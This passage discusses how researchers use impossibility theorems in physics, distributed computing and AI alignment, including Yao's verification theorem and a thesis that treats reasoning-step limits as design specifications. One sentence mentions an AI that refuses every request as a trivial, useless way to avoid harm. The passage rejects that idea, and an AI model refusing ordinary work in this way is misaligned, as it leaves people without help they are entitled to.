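People usually test the assumptions they already dislike. Dardashti notes that physicists who keep the goal commonly reject whichever single assumption seems least defensible. In 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen found a conflict between the completeness of quantum mechanics and locality, roughly the principle that what happens here can't instantly affect something far away. They kept locality and concluded that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Bell later showed that no local theory of the kind they hoped for could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

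Critics of Yao can make the same mistake. Someone who wants alignment to be possible will gladly relax the demand for perfection and then rely on random tests, without asking whether later inputs will resemble the tested ones. One safeguard is to tighten at least one assumption for every one relaxed.

A failed search for escapes is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an escape exists, and a search would find an existing one 30% of the time. One failed search lowers the probability that an escape exists from 50% to 41% (0.35/0.85). Repeated failures count for more, but only if the searchers try different things. Lynch reports that her hunches about whether a problem was solvable were wrong about half the time.

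The opposite temptation is to weaken the goal until anything meets it. An AI that refuses every request may do no harm, but nobody would pay to build it. In the 1970s, when Armin Cremers and Thomas Hibbard studied how processes share a resource, they had to state that an algorithm may not stop processes from requesting it. Otherwise, as Lynch explains, an algorithm could have "solved" the problem by preventing all requests.

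A goal can also be too strong for an equally trivial reason. Her example is a rule that every request must be granted, even if the current user never returns the resource. Yao's definition of perfect safety has this problem because it requires a policy to do zero harm on every input. If a doctor has one dose and two dying patients, every recommendation leaves someone to die, so no policy can meet the definition, however it is trained. It helps to ask whether someone who wanted the original goal would accept the new version.

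### When to stop

Lynch says the most obvious use of an impossibility result is knowing when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. She observes that most developers carry on anyway, because their goals are flexible and they may accept a system that works with high enough probability. Because of the theorem, they then have to state more carefully what their system achieves.

Dardashti instead treats giving up any element of a no-go theorem's contradiction as a possible way to reach the goal. A theorist can also split an assumption and give up only part of it. In 1984 Jon Jarrett divided a central assumption behind Bell's inequalities into two conditions, and denying either one avoids the result. Dardashti cautions that another theorem may still rule out the weaker assumption.

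Part of this disagreement comes from their subjects. Lynch's theorems concern models that computer scientists have defined, so an engineer can often check whether a network meets the conditions. Physicists don't know which mathematical structures nature requires, so a theorem in physics is much more likely to have left out an alternative. Alignment has both kinds of problem, because the size of a network's input is known but the definitions of "harm" and "safe" are still open to revision.

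Researchers can reasonably stop looking for a solution when the proof that none exists has survived checking and every assumption it uses really is part of the problem. By that standard, they can stop looking for a fast method that verifies every possible network exactly, but they have no comparable reason to stop designing networks that are easy to verify.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, proposes to use impossibility results as design specifications. A result qualifies if it meets three conditions:

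- Designers can calculate the boundary from things they can observe.
- The result gives the cost of crossing the boundary as a quantity.
- It leads to a definite rule about what to do.

Guo's main example is a limit on how many steps a language model can reason through reliably, which the thesis puts at 19 to 31 steps for twelve transformer architectures. The model reasons by itself on tasks up to the limit. The system repeats the work as a check on tasks between one and two times the limit, and hands longer tasks to an external tool.

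Yao's verification theorem doesn't qualify as it stands. It has a boundary, 2^−*m*, but no penalty for crossing it, and "develop new paradigms" is not a rule an engineer can follow. The small cases do suggest such a rule, which is to give critical decisions to components with so few possible inputs that a computer can check them all.

Using the limit on reasoning as a design specification also assumes that the limit is genuine. Guo claims that no amount of training can move it. If that is wrong, designers who follow the specification will restrict their systems unnecessarily. Guo's examples include models such as GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2, which are several generations old, so designers should measure the limit again on a current model before relying on it.
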